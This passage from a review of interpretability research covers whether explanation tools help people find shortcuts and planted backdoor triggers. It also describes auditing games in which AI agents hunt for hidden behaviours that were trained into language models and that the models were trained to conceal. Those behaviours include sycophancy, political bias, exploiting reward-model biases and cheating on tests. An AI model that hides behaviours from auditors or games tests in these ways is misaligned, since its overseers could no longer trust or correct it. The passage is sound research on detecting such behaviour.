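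Colin and colleagues also found that the methods with the highest faithfulness scores were not the most helpful. To score faithfulness, they deleted the pixels that a method ranked as most important and measured how far the model's confidence fell. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows why such scores can mislead. In one example, a model was certain that a piece of software was vulnerable. Deleting the fifth of the words ranked highest by either of two attribution methods lowered its confidence by 72 percentage points, but deleting a random fifth lowered it by 88 points. Poor measurement may therefore partly explain why Colin and colleagues found no link between faithfulness and usefulness.

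He and colleagues instead train a trigger into a model gradually and check whether the explanations highlight the trigger more as the model comes to depend on it. They report that the methods this test selects are much better at detecting and correcting faults, but they measure this automatically, without people reading the explanations.

### Which faults attribution maps reveal

A shortcut is only one kind of fault. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) classifies faults by where they arise. Data contamination is a defect in the training examples or their labels. Model contamination is damage to the model, for example when a programming error resets some of its parameters. Test-time contamination occurs when the model receives inputs unlike those it was trained on.

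For the first kind, they trained a network to tell birds from dogs after placing every bird against the sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network sorted pictures of sky and bamboo without animals with 97 per cent accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned the backgrounds. All 15 attribution methods they tested gave weight to the background. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the methods' maps scored between 0.78 and 0.98 when compared with the map expected from a network that used the background. When compared with a stricter expected map, which gave no weight to the animal, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 and the other two scored below 0.1.

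The maps were much less useful for finding wrong labels. The researchers swapped the labels of 10 per cent of the training images, then trained one network on the wrong labels and another on the right ones. When they compared the two networks' maps of the same image, the similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, so a developer looking at the map would be unlikely to notice the error.

To imitate damage to the model, they reset a network's layers one after another, starting with those nearest the output. As in the earlier experiment with random parameters, some maps hardly changed. These came from guided backpropagation and related methods, which alter the calculation that traces an output back to the input. Their maps did not depend on the later layers at all. For the third kind of fault, the researchers gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on digits, animals or everyday objects. Some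 of the maps looked much like those from a network trained on clothing, although their rankings of the pixels were often completely different.

The team then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw photographs, predictions and attribution maps, and rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend each classifier for sale. Across the three methods used to make the maps, the median rating was 4, 4 and 3 for a sound classifier and 1, 2 and 1 for one trained on wrong labels. Participants also rejected the classifier with a reset layer and the one tested on unfamiliar breeds. In rejecting these three classifiers, they relied mainly on the predictions, which were visibly wrong, and seldom on the maps.

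The classifier that used backgrounds got median ratings of 2, 2 and 3, with a wide spread, and some people still recommended it. Most participants said its maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected. Many saw evidence of a fault but did not act decisively on it, like the clinicians in Jabbour's study who saw saliency maps of a biased model.

Everyone in this experiment saw maps, so it can't show how much the maps helped beyond the predictions alone. Adebayo and colleagues also point out that people know what dogs look like and can spot a wrong answer themselves. On an unfamiliar task, participants might have relied more on the maps because they would have had no other way to judge the classifier.

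### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Someone who tests an explanation method on a planted background knows to look at the background, but a developer who receives a finished model usually doesn't know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, therefore tested known and unknown shortcuts separately. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in images of one class, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs.

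To confirm that a model used the cue, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the class associated with the cue. They called a model faulty if more than 85 per cent switched and sound if fewer than 10 per cent did. They then made three comparisons between attribution maps. These are the similarity scores for the tag in hand X-rays, where the models had to estimate the age of the bones:

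| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model on tagged images, and a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Faulty and sound models on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Faulty and sound models on tagged images | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |

The first row shows that the maps highlight the tag if a developer knows to examine a tagged image. High scores in the third row are bad because they mean that a sound model's map resembles a faulty model's and could raise a false alarm. Guided backpropagation was the best at highlighting a tag that the model used, but also the most likely to highlight a tag that the model ignored.

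The second row represents a developer who doesn't know about the tag and happens to examine only images without it. If the two models' maps look the same, the developer will see nothing wrong. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods do not reveal an unknown shortcut, but the scores alone don't prove this. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, so for three of the four methods the faulty model's maps looked different from the other model's. But a developer normally has only one model and nothing to compare its maps with. Even a map that looked odd would not reveal the tag, because the image has no tag.

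This is also a harsh version of the problem. If a tag appears on half of a hospital's X-rays, a developer who looks at a few maps will come across it. The second row fits better when the cue is rare. Cues that people can't easily see are even harder to find, and the maps did not reliably identify the blurred background even when the researchers knew about it.

The team also tested two other kinds of explanation. TCAV measures how strongly a model's answers depend on a concept, which the user defines with examples, such as striped images. When the researchers tested for the planted cues, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, the faulty and sound models gave similar results. The other method lists the training images that most influenced a prediction, and it too required the user to start from an image containing the cue.

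In the accompanying experiment, 200 people rated whether they would recommend dog-breed classifiers, using the same five-point scale as in 2020. About half of them had trained a model before. The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts and told the other nothing. The median ratings were:

| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
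|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made the uninformed group more doubtful, lowering the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and people who saw influential training images gave the sound model the same rating. Only people who had heard about shortcuts and also saw TCAV results rejected the faulty model.

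These results suggest that explanations work best for people who already suspect that the model relies on the cue, although in theory they are most valuable when nobody suspects it. Someone with that suspicion could test it more directly by editing the cue out of the images.

### Triggers that are missing from the data

Attribution maps can't highlight a cue that appears in none of the developer's images. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested tools that generate new images instead. Given a possible output, such as "bullfrog", these tools build a picture that pushes the network towards it. If the network has learned to call anything with a smiley sticker a bullfrog, the generated picture should resemble the sticker.

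The team planted 12 triggers in an image network by altering a small fraction of its training images, about one in 3,000 for most triggers. Four were stickers, four were styles applied to the whole image, such as wood grain, and four were everyday objects. The network learned, for instance, to label photographs containing a fork as cicadas. The stickers and styles changed its answer 82 to 100 per cent of the time, and the objects 31 to 43 per cent.

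The researchers first tested 16 attribution tools on images that already contained the stickers, an advantage a developer would not have. Most struggled to mark the sticker better than a simple edge detector. The researchers then showed pictures from nine generating tools to 1,000 people, who had to pick each trigger from eight options. Guessing would have been right 12.5 per cent of the time. People did much better than that with some tools, but no single tool let them identify more than half of the triggers, and none worked for the triggers that were styles. People who saw the pictures from all nine tools did best, though the difference from the best single tool could be due to chance.

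Finding a trigger in practice would be harder in one respect, because developers don't get a list of eight options that includes the right answer. Casper and colleagues add that planted triggers tend to be unusually strong associations, so real faults may be harder to find. They also caution against dismissing a tool based on only 12 triggers and a multiple-choice survey. Other researchers have since planted hidden behaviours in language models and used AI agents to search for them.

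### How people read the tools

Even experienced professionals can misread explanations. *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) reports how data scientists used two tools to look for common problems in building and evaluating models. The researchers observed 11 data scientists at work and surveyed 197. One tool was SHAP, and the other displays a generalised additive model, a readable model that adds up a separate curve for each feature. Few participants could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed, and the researchers conclude that data scientists trust these tools too much and misuse them. Because the additive model is itself readable, unfaithful explanations are unlikely to be the whole problem. Kaur and colleagues (2024) cite several studies that reached similar conclusions about practitioners and lay users.

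A summary of the whole model may be easier to use than many explanations of single cases. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which participants tried to work out how models detect fake hotel reviews. They edited reviews to lower a model's confidence in its verdict, without changing what the review said about the stay. They practised with explanations and were then tested without them.

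One model added up a weight for each word. People who had seen the weights during practice lowered its confidence by an average of 8.9 percentage points in the test, compared with 5.9 for people who had seen no explanations. The other model was BERT, an early language model. Highlighting the important words in each review, using either LIME or integrated gradients, did not help people lower its confidence. People did better when they saw word weights from a simple model that the researchers had trained to imitate BERT.

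None of these explanations clearly helped people to predict a model's verdicts. People predicted 54.5 per cent of the simple model's verdicts correctly if they had seen its weights and 53.1 per cent if they hadn't. Arora and colleagues argue that someone may learn a few of a model's cues without knowing how the model combines them. Knowing one improper cue could be enough for debugging.

### From finding a fault to repairing it

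Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether people could repair a model with a naturally occurring fault. A classifier had learned to separate posts about Christianity from posts about atheism partly by authors' names and message headers. It scored 94.0 per cent on test posts from the same collection but only 57.3 per cent on websites about the same subjects. A version trained on cleaned data scored 88.6 per cent on the posts and 69.0 per cent on the websites. Anyone choosing by the scores on the test posts would have picked the worse classifier, but online workers who compared explanations of the two were good at picking the better one.

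Other workers, none of them experts in machine learning, then looked at the explanations and marked words that the worse classifier should not use. The researchers deleted those words, retrained the classifier and repeated the process twice with new workers. Each round took an average of 3.6 minutes, and the resulting classifiers were much more accurate on the websites. The experiment had no comparison group that chose words from a plain list, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement required explanations.

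Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, let users correct a model's explanations during training. Their system shows a user its prediction and a LIME explanation. If the prediction is right but the explanation highlights something irrelevant, the user marks that part. The system then makes copies of the example with the marked part changed at random and the label unchanged, so that the part no longer helps to predict the label.

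They tested this on small pictures of clothing with a grey patch in one corner. In the training images, the shade of the patch depended on the type of clothing, but in the test images it was random. Without corrections, the network was right 48 per cent of the time. Adding one altered copy of each training image raised accuracy to 82 per cent, and adding more copies raised it above 85. The gain is an upper limit on what a user might achieve, because a program supplied the corrections and always identified the patch correctly.

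Teso and Kersting asked 17 students to judge a simpler system, but not to correct it. The students watched it learn a rule about tiny black-and-white images. Without explanations, 35 per cent believed it had learned the right rule. The figure was 65 per cent when the explanations came to match the rule and 12 per cent when they did not, although the predictions were the same in all three cases. The students knew the rule in advance, which made a wrong explanation easy to recognise.

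*Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) presents SPIRE, a method that doesn't require anyone to suspect a particular cue. It erases one kind of object from photographs and counts how often the model changes its answer about another. For example, when a photograph contained a tennis racket, a model trained on COCO, a large photograph collection, detected the racket 86.6 per cent of the time if people were present but only 41.2 per cent of the time if they weren't. When SPIRE erased the people and left the racket, the model's answer changed 63 per cent of the time. A saliency map of one such photograph could have suggested that the model was ignoring the person.

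SPIRE tested about 2,700 pairs of objects and found 29 in which erasing one object changed the model's answer about the other at least 40 per cent of the time. A person then decides whether each pattern is a fault. To repair one, SPIRE adds edited images until the presence of one object no longer predicts the label for the other. Suppose 200 training images consist of 90 with a racket and a person, 10 with only a racket, 10 with only a person and 90 with neither. SPIRE adds 80 edited images to each of the two small groups, so all four groups have 90.

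Repairing the models improved their average precision, a score out of 100 for detecting objects, on data where the cue was no help. The COCO model's score rose from 46.2 to 47.3, and the gap in detection between images with and without the cue shrank by 14 per cent. In another test, a model relied on aeroplanes to tell runways from streets, and the repair raised its score from 48.9 to 83.2. Both models scored slightly lower on the original data, as we would expect when a model loses a cue that works there.

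Plumb and colleagues make a systematic series of edits to images instead of having people read maps, so their method is closer to a stress test than to most explanations. Its main version can only test objects that somebody has already outlined in the images, so it would not test a hospital tag that nobody had labelled.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has made more progress on repairing faults than on human searches for them. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) trained models on data with strong shortcuts and supplied the correct reasons along with the labels. On all three datasets, these models did better on clean test data than models trained without reasons. The method requires someone to know the correct reasons, so it doesn't help with a shortcut that nobody has noticed. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*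 (2026) compares correction methods when data are scarce and the shortcut is strong, as is common in safety-critical uses. It also notes that several research communities work on this problem but mostly cite their own members.

Some tests have no human participants. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025), researchers planted coughs in recordings used to train a model that recognises emotions in speech. An explanation method located the coughs with a score of 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers expect that such explanations would reveal the problem to a developer who didn't know about it. That expectation calls for caution, because participants in the experiments with people often saw a cue highlighted and still did not reject the model.

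*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) studies models that first score a set of concepts and then use those scores to reach an answer, so a user can reject a concept directly. In six sessions, computer science graduate students marked the concepts they considered spurious on four tasks. Judging a list of concepts is easier than interpreting hundreds of maps, but people could still miss a shortcut that the model doesn't represent as a separate concept.

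Sparse autoencoders might remove the need to guess a cue in advance, because they produce a list of features without anyone specifying what to look for. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes the results so far as mixed. Sparse autoencoders show promise when data are scarce or corrupted, especially if the shortcut is simple, and can help find mislabelled examples, which attribution maps failed to reveal in 2020. But they often fail on data unlike the training data, and detecting shortcuts is still hard with current methods. The 2022 finding about unsuspected cues therefore still holds for the methods it tested, and newer methods have not clearly overcome the problem.

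## Tests in which AI agents search for planted behaviours

Some faults in language models, such as a slight political bias that appears only on certain topics, are hard to see in any single output. To test whether interpretability tools help find them, researchers train a model to have a particular behaviour and not to disclose it, then ask an investigator to work out what the behaviour is. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) calls this an auditing game. A tool's uplift is how much it raises the investigator's success rate.

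Some of these games used teams of people, who can't repeat a game once they know the answer. An AI agent can start afresh any number of times, so researchers can repeat the same investigation with different tools and average the results.

### AuditBench

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. The behaviours include flattering every user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The team planted each behaviour by training on either example conversations (transcripts) or invented documents that describe the behaviour. It then trained the models not to disclose their behaviours, using either a weaker or a stronger method. This made four models for each behaviour, or 56 in all.

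The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The team compared 13 configurations, one in which the agent could only chat with the model and 12 that each added a tool. The agent submitted ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. The team ran each configuration 16 times on each model, for a total of 896 runs per configuration.

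Five of the tools read or alter the model's activations. One is a sparse autoencoder, and another is the logit lens, which converts activations from the middle of the network into the words they would predict if the network stopped there. A third is an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. The other two steer the model by adding a fixed pattern to its activations while it writes. One pattern is meant to make the model more honest, and the other comes from prompts that tend to draw out confessions.

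The other seven tools work only with text. For example, the agent can write the first few words of the model's reply, or have the model continue a document instead of answering a question. With three of them, a second language model generates varied prompts and the agent sees all the results.

| What the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Model continues a document, generated prompts | 58.0% |
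| Model writes the user's next message, generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Agent's helper starts the model's reply, generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without the prompt generator | 34.5–35.0% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The prompt generator accounted for nearly all of the improvement, since the same techniques did no better than chat without it. The best tool also worked much better on models trained on documents than on those trained on transcripts. It succeeded in 86.6 and 82.6 per cent of runs on the two document-trained groups, which implies an average of only about 31 per cent on the others. A model that has learned its behaviour from documents may well write similar ones when asked to continue a text, so some of the tool's success probably comes from recovering training material.

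The tools that use activations also helped most on models trained on documents. With the weaker training against disclosure, they averaged 46.9 per cent on these models, compared with 40.2 for chat alone, and 34.4 per cent on models trained on transcripts, compared with 33.5. With the stronger training, they did worse than chat alone, by 3.5 percentage points on the document models and 3.8 on the transcript models. Because the four groups are the same size, the average uplift across all 56 models is almost zero. It is this low largely because of honesty steering. The other four tools average about 3 points above chat alone.

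Some tools also helped much more with particular behaviours than they did on average. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. In the version trained on documents with the weaker method, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the sparse autoencoder, which listed features related to AI governance and criticism of government. It found the behaviour in 14 runs with the activation oracle and in 15 with each of two tools with generated prompts. Looking inside the model therefore helped, but well-chosen prompts worked at least as well.

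### Why evidence may not help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools revealed relevant evidence when tested alone but did not make the agent more successful. They suggest three reasons for this.

Agents often fail to use a tool, or use it badly. In two thirds of the runs where agents could have the model continue a document, they never did. When agents could write the start of the model's reply, they often chose words the model would probably have used anyway, which revealed nothing new.

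Tools can also distract agents. Honesty steering often made models admit to faults they did not have, and agents then spent their time on false leads. Another tool supplied 50 ready-made conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Agents that read summaries of these conversations questioned the model about a third as often as agents that could only chat with it, and missed behaviours that ordinary questions would have revealed.

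Finally, an agent may see the right evidence but not think of the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder listed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but agents responded by asking general questions about puzzles and code. Clinicians had similar trouble with the saliency maps in Jabbour's study. A more capable agent might do better, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow.

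Some tools, however, provide little useful evidence. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving the agent a tool's output directly, so that it did not have to decide when to use the tool. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed facts. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the facts. The agent saw ten of a model's decisions, with or without one tool's output for the same ten cases, and predicted the model's decisions in other cases.

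When models had not been trained to explain themselves, the agent predicted 75.0 per cent of their decisions correctly from the ten examples alone. Accuracy rose to 79.7 per cent with relevance patching, a feature attribution method, but was 74.9 per cent with a sparse autoencoder and 74.6 per cent with the logit lens. When the researchers had trained models to describe their rules truthfully, the agent did best by reading those descriptions, reaching 81.8 per cent. When the descriptions were false, the agent scored 73.1 per cent by reading them, slightly worse than when it ignored them. A tool can therefore seem useful if researchers don't check whether asking the model would have worked as well.

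Zhong and colleagues also derive a limit on what a tool could add for a perfect reasoner:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

Here I is the information that the tool's output gives about the model's next decision, beyond what the investigator already has from the earlier decisions, the model's own explanation and the new case. If I is zero, the tool is useless however clever the agent is. A tool that reads activations can supply new information, unlike an explanation calculated only from a model's inputs and outputs, but it may not show which facts the decision depends on. Whether a fact belonged to the hidden rule accounted for about 56 per cent of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but at most about 2 per cent for the logit lens and the sparse autoencoder. The logit lens scores mostly reflected which fact the model was reading, regardless of whether the decision depended on it.

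### How a natural-language autoencoder is trained

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build a natural-language autoencoder from two copies of the model they are studying. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation h in its prompt where a word would normally go, and writes a text z about it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only z and outputs AR(z), its estimate of h.

Training starts with imitation, because an untrained verbaliser writes nonsense when given an activation. Another language model reads passages cut off at random points and describes the features most useful for predicting the next words. The verbaliser learns to write this description from the activation at the cut-off point, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the description.

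The two copies then train together on activations that have no ready-made descriptions. The aim is to minimise the reconstruction loss, the average squared distance between the original activation and the reconstruction:

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, which moves its estimates closer to the originals. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, which makes it more likely to write the kind of text that led to accurate reconstructions. A penalty for drifting too far from ordinary language helps keep the texts readable.

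To report how well this works, the researchers compare the loss with the error from always guessing the average activation, h̄:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

A score of 0 means the texts are no better than that guess, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. The score is about 0.3 to 0.4 after the imitation stage and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end, so 20% to 40% of the variation is still missing.

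The loss does not reward truth, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code that allowed good reconstruction but meant nothing to a reader. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reworded the texts, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which suggests that the ordinary meaning of the words carries most of the information. But the texts contained false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved. Claims were more reliable when they concerned general themes rather than details, and when they recurred at several neighbouring words.

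Better reconstruction doesn't always make the texts more useful either. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained autoencoders for a smaller open model, Qwen3-8B, and tested them repeatedly during training. Every score improved over the first 100 rounds. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the texts revealed less about when a book was written and how the model had solved a mathematics problem. They suggest that training may replace details useful to an auditor with others that help more with reconstruction. Rewarding true claims in a short final stage made the texts considerably more accurate, but a longer stage made them vague.

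They also found that Qwen3-8B could identify an author's native language more accurately from the autoencoder's texts than from the author's own essay. This suggests that Qwen3-8B's activations contained information the model did not report when asked directly. However, Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than Qwen3-8B from the essays alone, so an auditor who wants facts about a text may do well simply to have a better model read it.

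### The autoencoder's auditing test

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted motive. Its training data included documents about an invented paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford, on the biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The paper listed 52 biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them without saying why.

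An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the model with different sets of tools. To succeed, the agent had to find the root cause, that the model was exploiting what it had learned about reward models' biases, and not just list odd behaviours. Another model graded the agent's reports using a rubric that two of the researchers had checked against their own judgements of 22 reports.

With the natural-language autoencoder, agents sometimes found the root cause even when they could not search the training data. In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate and applied the autoencoder to the response. The autoencoder's texts described the behaviour as a known reward-model bias. In this Anthropic test, the autoencoder raised the success rate more than fourfold, though agents still failed most of the time. It helped them connect behaviours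 to their cause but did not significantly increase the number of behaviours they found.

Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help the agents, whichever other tools they had. They revealed features for single biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connects the biases. The researchers had trained both the sparse and the natural-language autoencoders on general text that did not include the invented documents. The natural-language autoencoder had an advantage because it started as a copy of the test model, so it already contained what that model had learned. An auditor therefore needs access to the model itself but not to its training data.

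The researchers also knew which layer to train the autoencoders on, because earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias there. When they used a later layer, the texts often mentioned particular biases but not reward models. An auditor investigating an unknown fault would not know which layer to choose and might have to train several autoencoders, which takes a lot of computation. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

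When agents could search only the pretraining corpus, the large body of text from the first stage of training, they often searched for "reward model" and found the invented paper almost immediately. The autoencoder did not help them. Agents that could search all the training data did worse, because they expected the cause to be in the later stages and mostly searched there. The autoencoder did help these agents, so its benefit depended on the agent not already looking in the right place. This evidence comes from a single test model.

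### Are planted behaviours too easy to read?

All these tests assume that a planted behaviour is about as hard to find as a natural one. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt this. Researchers usually plant a behaviour by fine-tuning a finished model on a narrow set of examples. Minder and colleagues compared 33 such models with their originals by running each pair on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text and averaging the difference in activations over the first few words.

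These differences revealed the subject of the fine-tuning even though the text was unrelated to it. For a model trained on false facts about baking, they translated into words such as "culinary". An agent that saw this evidence and could send the models five prompts identified the general aim of the fine-tuning for 91 per cent of the models. The best agent without the evidence could send 50 prompts and succeeded for 39 per cent.

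Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can reduce its error by representing baking all the time. To test this, they replaced the relevant part of the activations with the original model's values. Performance on the fine-tuning data got worse for all three models, while performance on unrelated text improved for two of them, as expected if the models had overfitted. Broad training of the kind that turns a raw language model into a chatbot left few or no traces.

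This could inflate the results of several tools. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that natural-language autoencoders applied to such differences recovered the secret word from most models trained to hide one. They did worse than the best comparison methods at detecting emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad advice makes a model behave badly more generally. In AuditBench, tools that use activations helped mainly on models trained on documents, and Minder and colleagues also found readable traces in models of that kind.

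One way to reduce these traces is to mix unrelated material into the fine-tuning data. Minder and colleagues found that even one unrelated example for every ten relevant ones greatly weakened the traces, though sometimes the model also learned the behaviour less well. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested their method on models whose fine-tuning data was 90 per cent ordinary conversation. Each model gave hints about a secret word without stating it. Their activation oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier tool that used activations. This suggests that activation oracles don't depend entirely on undiluted fine-tuning, but Karvonen and colleagues accept that their test models are still narrow and simplified.

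However, mixing in unrelated data is not a dependable remedy. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven methods to train 61 small models to have one of three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines when the conversation turned to military matters. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. Adding unrelated data made the habit harder for activation oracles to identify in two of eight comparisons and easier in two, and made little difference in the other four.

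How the model had acquired the habit mattered more. The habit was often harder to detect when Szablewski and colleagues built it into a chatbot's normal training instead of adding it afterwards. They also trained 96 models on the outputs of models that already had a habit or had been instructed to show one. Activation oracles identified the habit 41.1 per cent of the time in directly trained models but only 16.3 per cent of the time in models trained on those models' outputs. The latter may lack traces left by the odd style of the original training data. The models were small and the habits trivial, but the results are a strong reason not to judge a tool on models made in only one way.

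Planting a behaviour can also make a model harder to interpret. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that fine-tuning had damaged many existing test models, which repeated themselves in ordinary conversation or gave no reasons for their answers. Across 19 of the models from Szablewski and colleagues' study, the logit lens revealed more about the planted behaviour in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Wang and colleagues therefore recommend blending the fine-tuned model back towards the original. They advise against routinely adding chat data because it made the models' written reasoning less like the original's.

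The relationship was not consistent in their own tests. They trained models to make biased medical decisions based on a patient's sex, age or race, and an agent investigated 163 of them. Models with a racial bias revealed more about it if they had kept more medical knowledge, but models with a gender bias revealed less if they had kept more of their conversational ability. The tools' usefulness also varied. All three tools that used activations helped the agent find the racial bias, but honesty steering made the agent worse at finding the age bias.

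Zhong and colleagues defend tests on planted behaviours by arguing that a tool that fails on a simple, artificial rule is unlikely to succeed on a real model. That argument is weaker if fine-tuning has damaged the test model. When Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the models from *Pando* by a gentler method, the logit lens improved most on those that recovered most of their general ability. Some of the failures may therefore be due more to the test models than to the tool. Successes are also hard to generalise, and *Would this change your answer?* says it is unclear whether uplift on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones, which it tests with counterfactual experiments.

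## Tests on natural behaviours and against simpler methods

Behaviours that arise in ordinary training lack the telltale traces that deliberately planting a behaviour can leave, but nobody knows their causes for certain. Researchers can still test an explanation's predictions. For example, if one word in the prompt causes a model's mistake, changing that word should stop the mistake.

### Predicting a model's other answers

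*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to the explanations language models write for their own answers. An explanation has counterfactual simulatability if it helps an observer predict what the model does when the input changes. Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that they can't, it is right about penguins, but its explanation has misled the reader about how it answers such questions.

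Chen and colleagues measure this with precision:

precision = correct predictions / questions on which the explanation allows a prediction

For example, if an explanation implies answers to six of ten related questions, and the model gives the implied answer to five of those six, precision is 5/6 (83 per cent). A second measure, generality, is higher when the questions an explanation covers differ more from one another, because an explanation that covers only near-copies of the original question is of little use.

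Explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80 per cent on yes-or-no questions, where guessing would give 50 per cent. In one case, GPT-4 said that a bacon sandwich is hard to get in Casablanca because people in Morocco rarely eat pork, but also said that pork belly is not hard to find there. Explanations that people found more plausible were no more precise, so training models to write explanations that people approve of may not make them more informative.

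Simulatability also differs from faithfulness. Chen and colleagues point out that a printout of a model's weights is perfectly faithful, but no reader could use it to predict the model's answers.

### Odd behaviours in real conversations

Most tests of this kind plant a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's opinion about the right answer, and check whether the hint changed the model's response. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (August 2026) study behaviours that arise naturally. Their automated pipeline, CHIVE, runs a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations, and collects 30 responses to each. An investigating agent, Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30 per cent of the responses. It then edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways to test possible causes, collecting 30 new responses each time. Another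 model counts how often the behaviour occurs, using a yes-or-no question fixed in advance.

One prompt asked Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, to explain an animation script. The script included a function called randomNum(max, min), which picks a random whole number from 0 up to max − 1 and adds min. So randomNum(10, 2) returns a number between 2 and 11. Gemma often stated that the range was 2 to 9, as if max were the upper limit. These are some of the edits that the agent tried:

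| Version of the prompt | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| Original | 87% (26 of 30) |
| Parameters renamed "a" and "b" | 3% (1 of 30) |
| Parameters renamed "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Parameters renamed "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Comment added on what the parameters do | 73% |
| Function shown without the rest of the script | 93% |

The error nearly disappeared with neutral names and was common with other names that suggest limits. It did not depend on the rest of the script, and a correct comment barely reduced it. This is strong evidence that the names cause the error, but it doesn't show how Gemma's internal computation produces a wrong range from those names.

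### The test of three interpretability tools

Karvonen and colleagues used these results to test whether tools that read activations help an agent predict the effect of an edit. They wrote claims that a given edit would change how often a behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and excluded the cases in between. The false claims were plausible because the investigating agent had thought those edits worth trying. After removing vague, unrepeatable and confounded cases, they had 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B.

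A second agent, Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs, it could also use an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times per claim. All three tools had helped in earlier tests with planted behaviours.

The team scored the estimates with AUROC, the chance that the agent gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. If the agent gives two true claims probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, and two false claims 0.6 and 0.2, it ranks three of the four true-false pairs correctly, so the AUROC is 0.75.

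No tool improved the score. The team repeated the test with two other companies' models as the predicting agent:

| What the agent had | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

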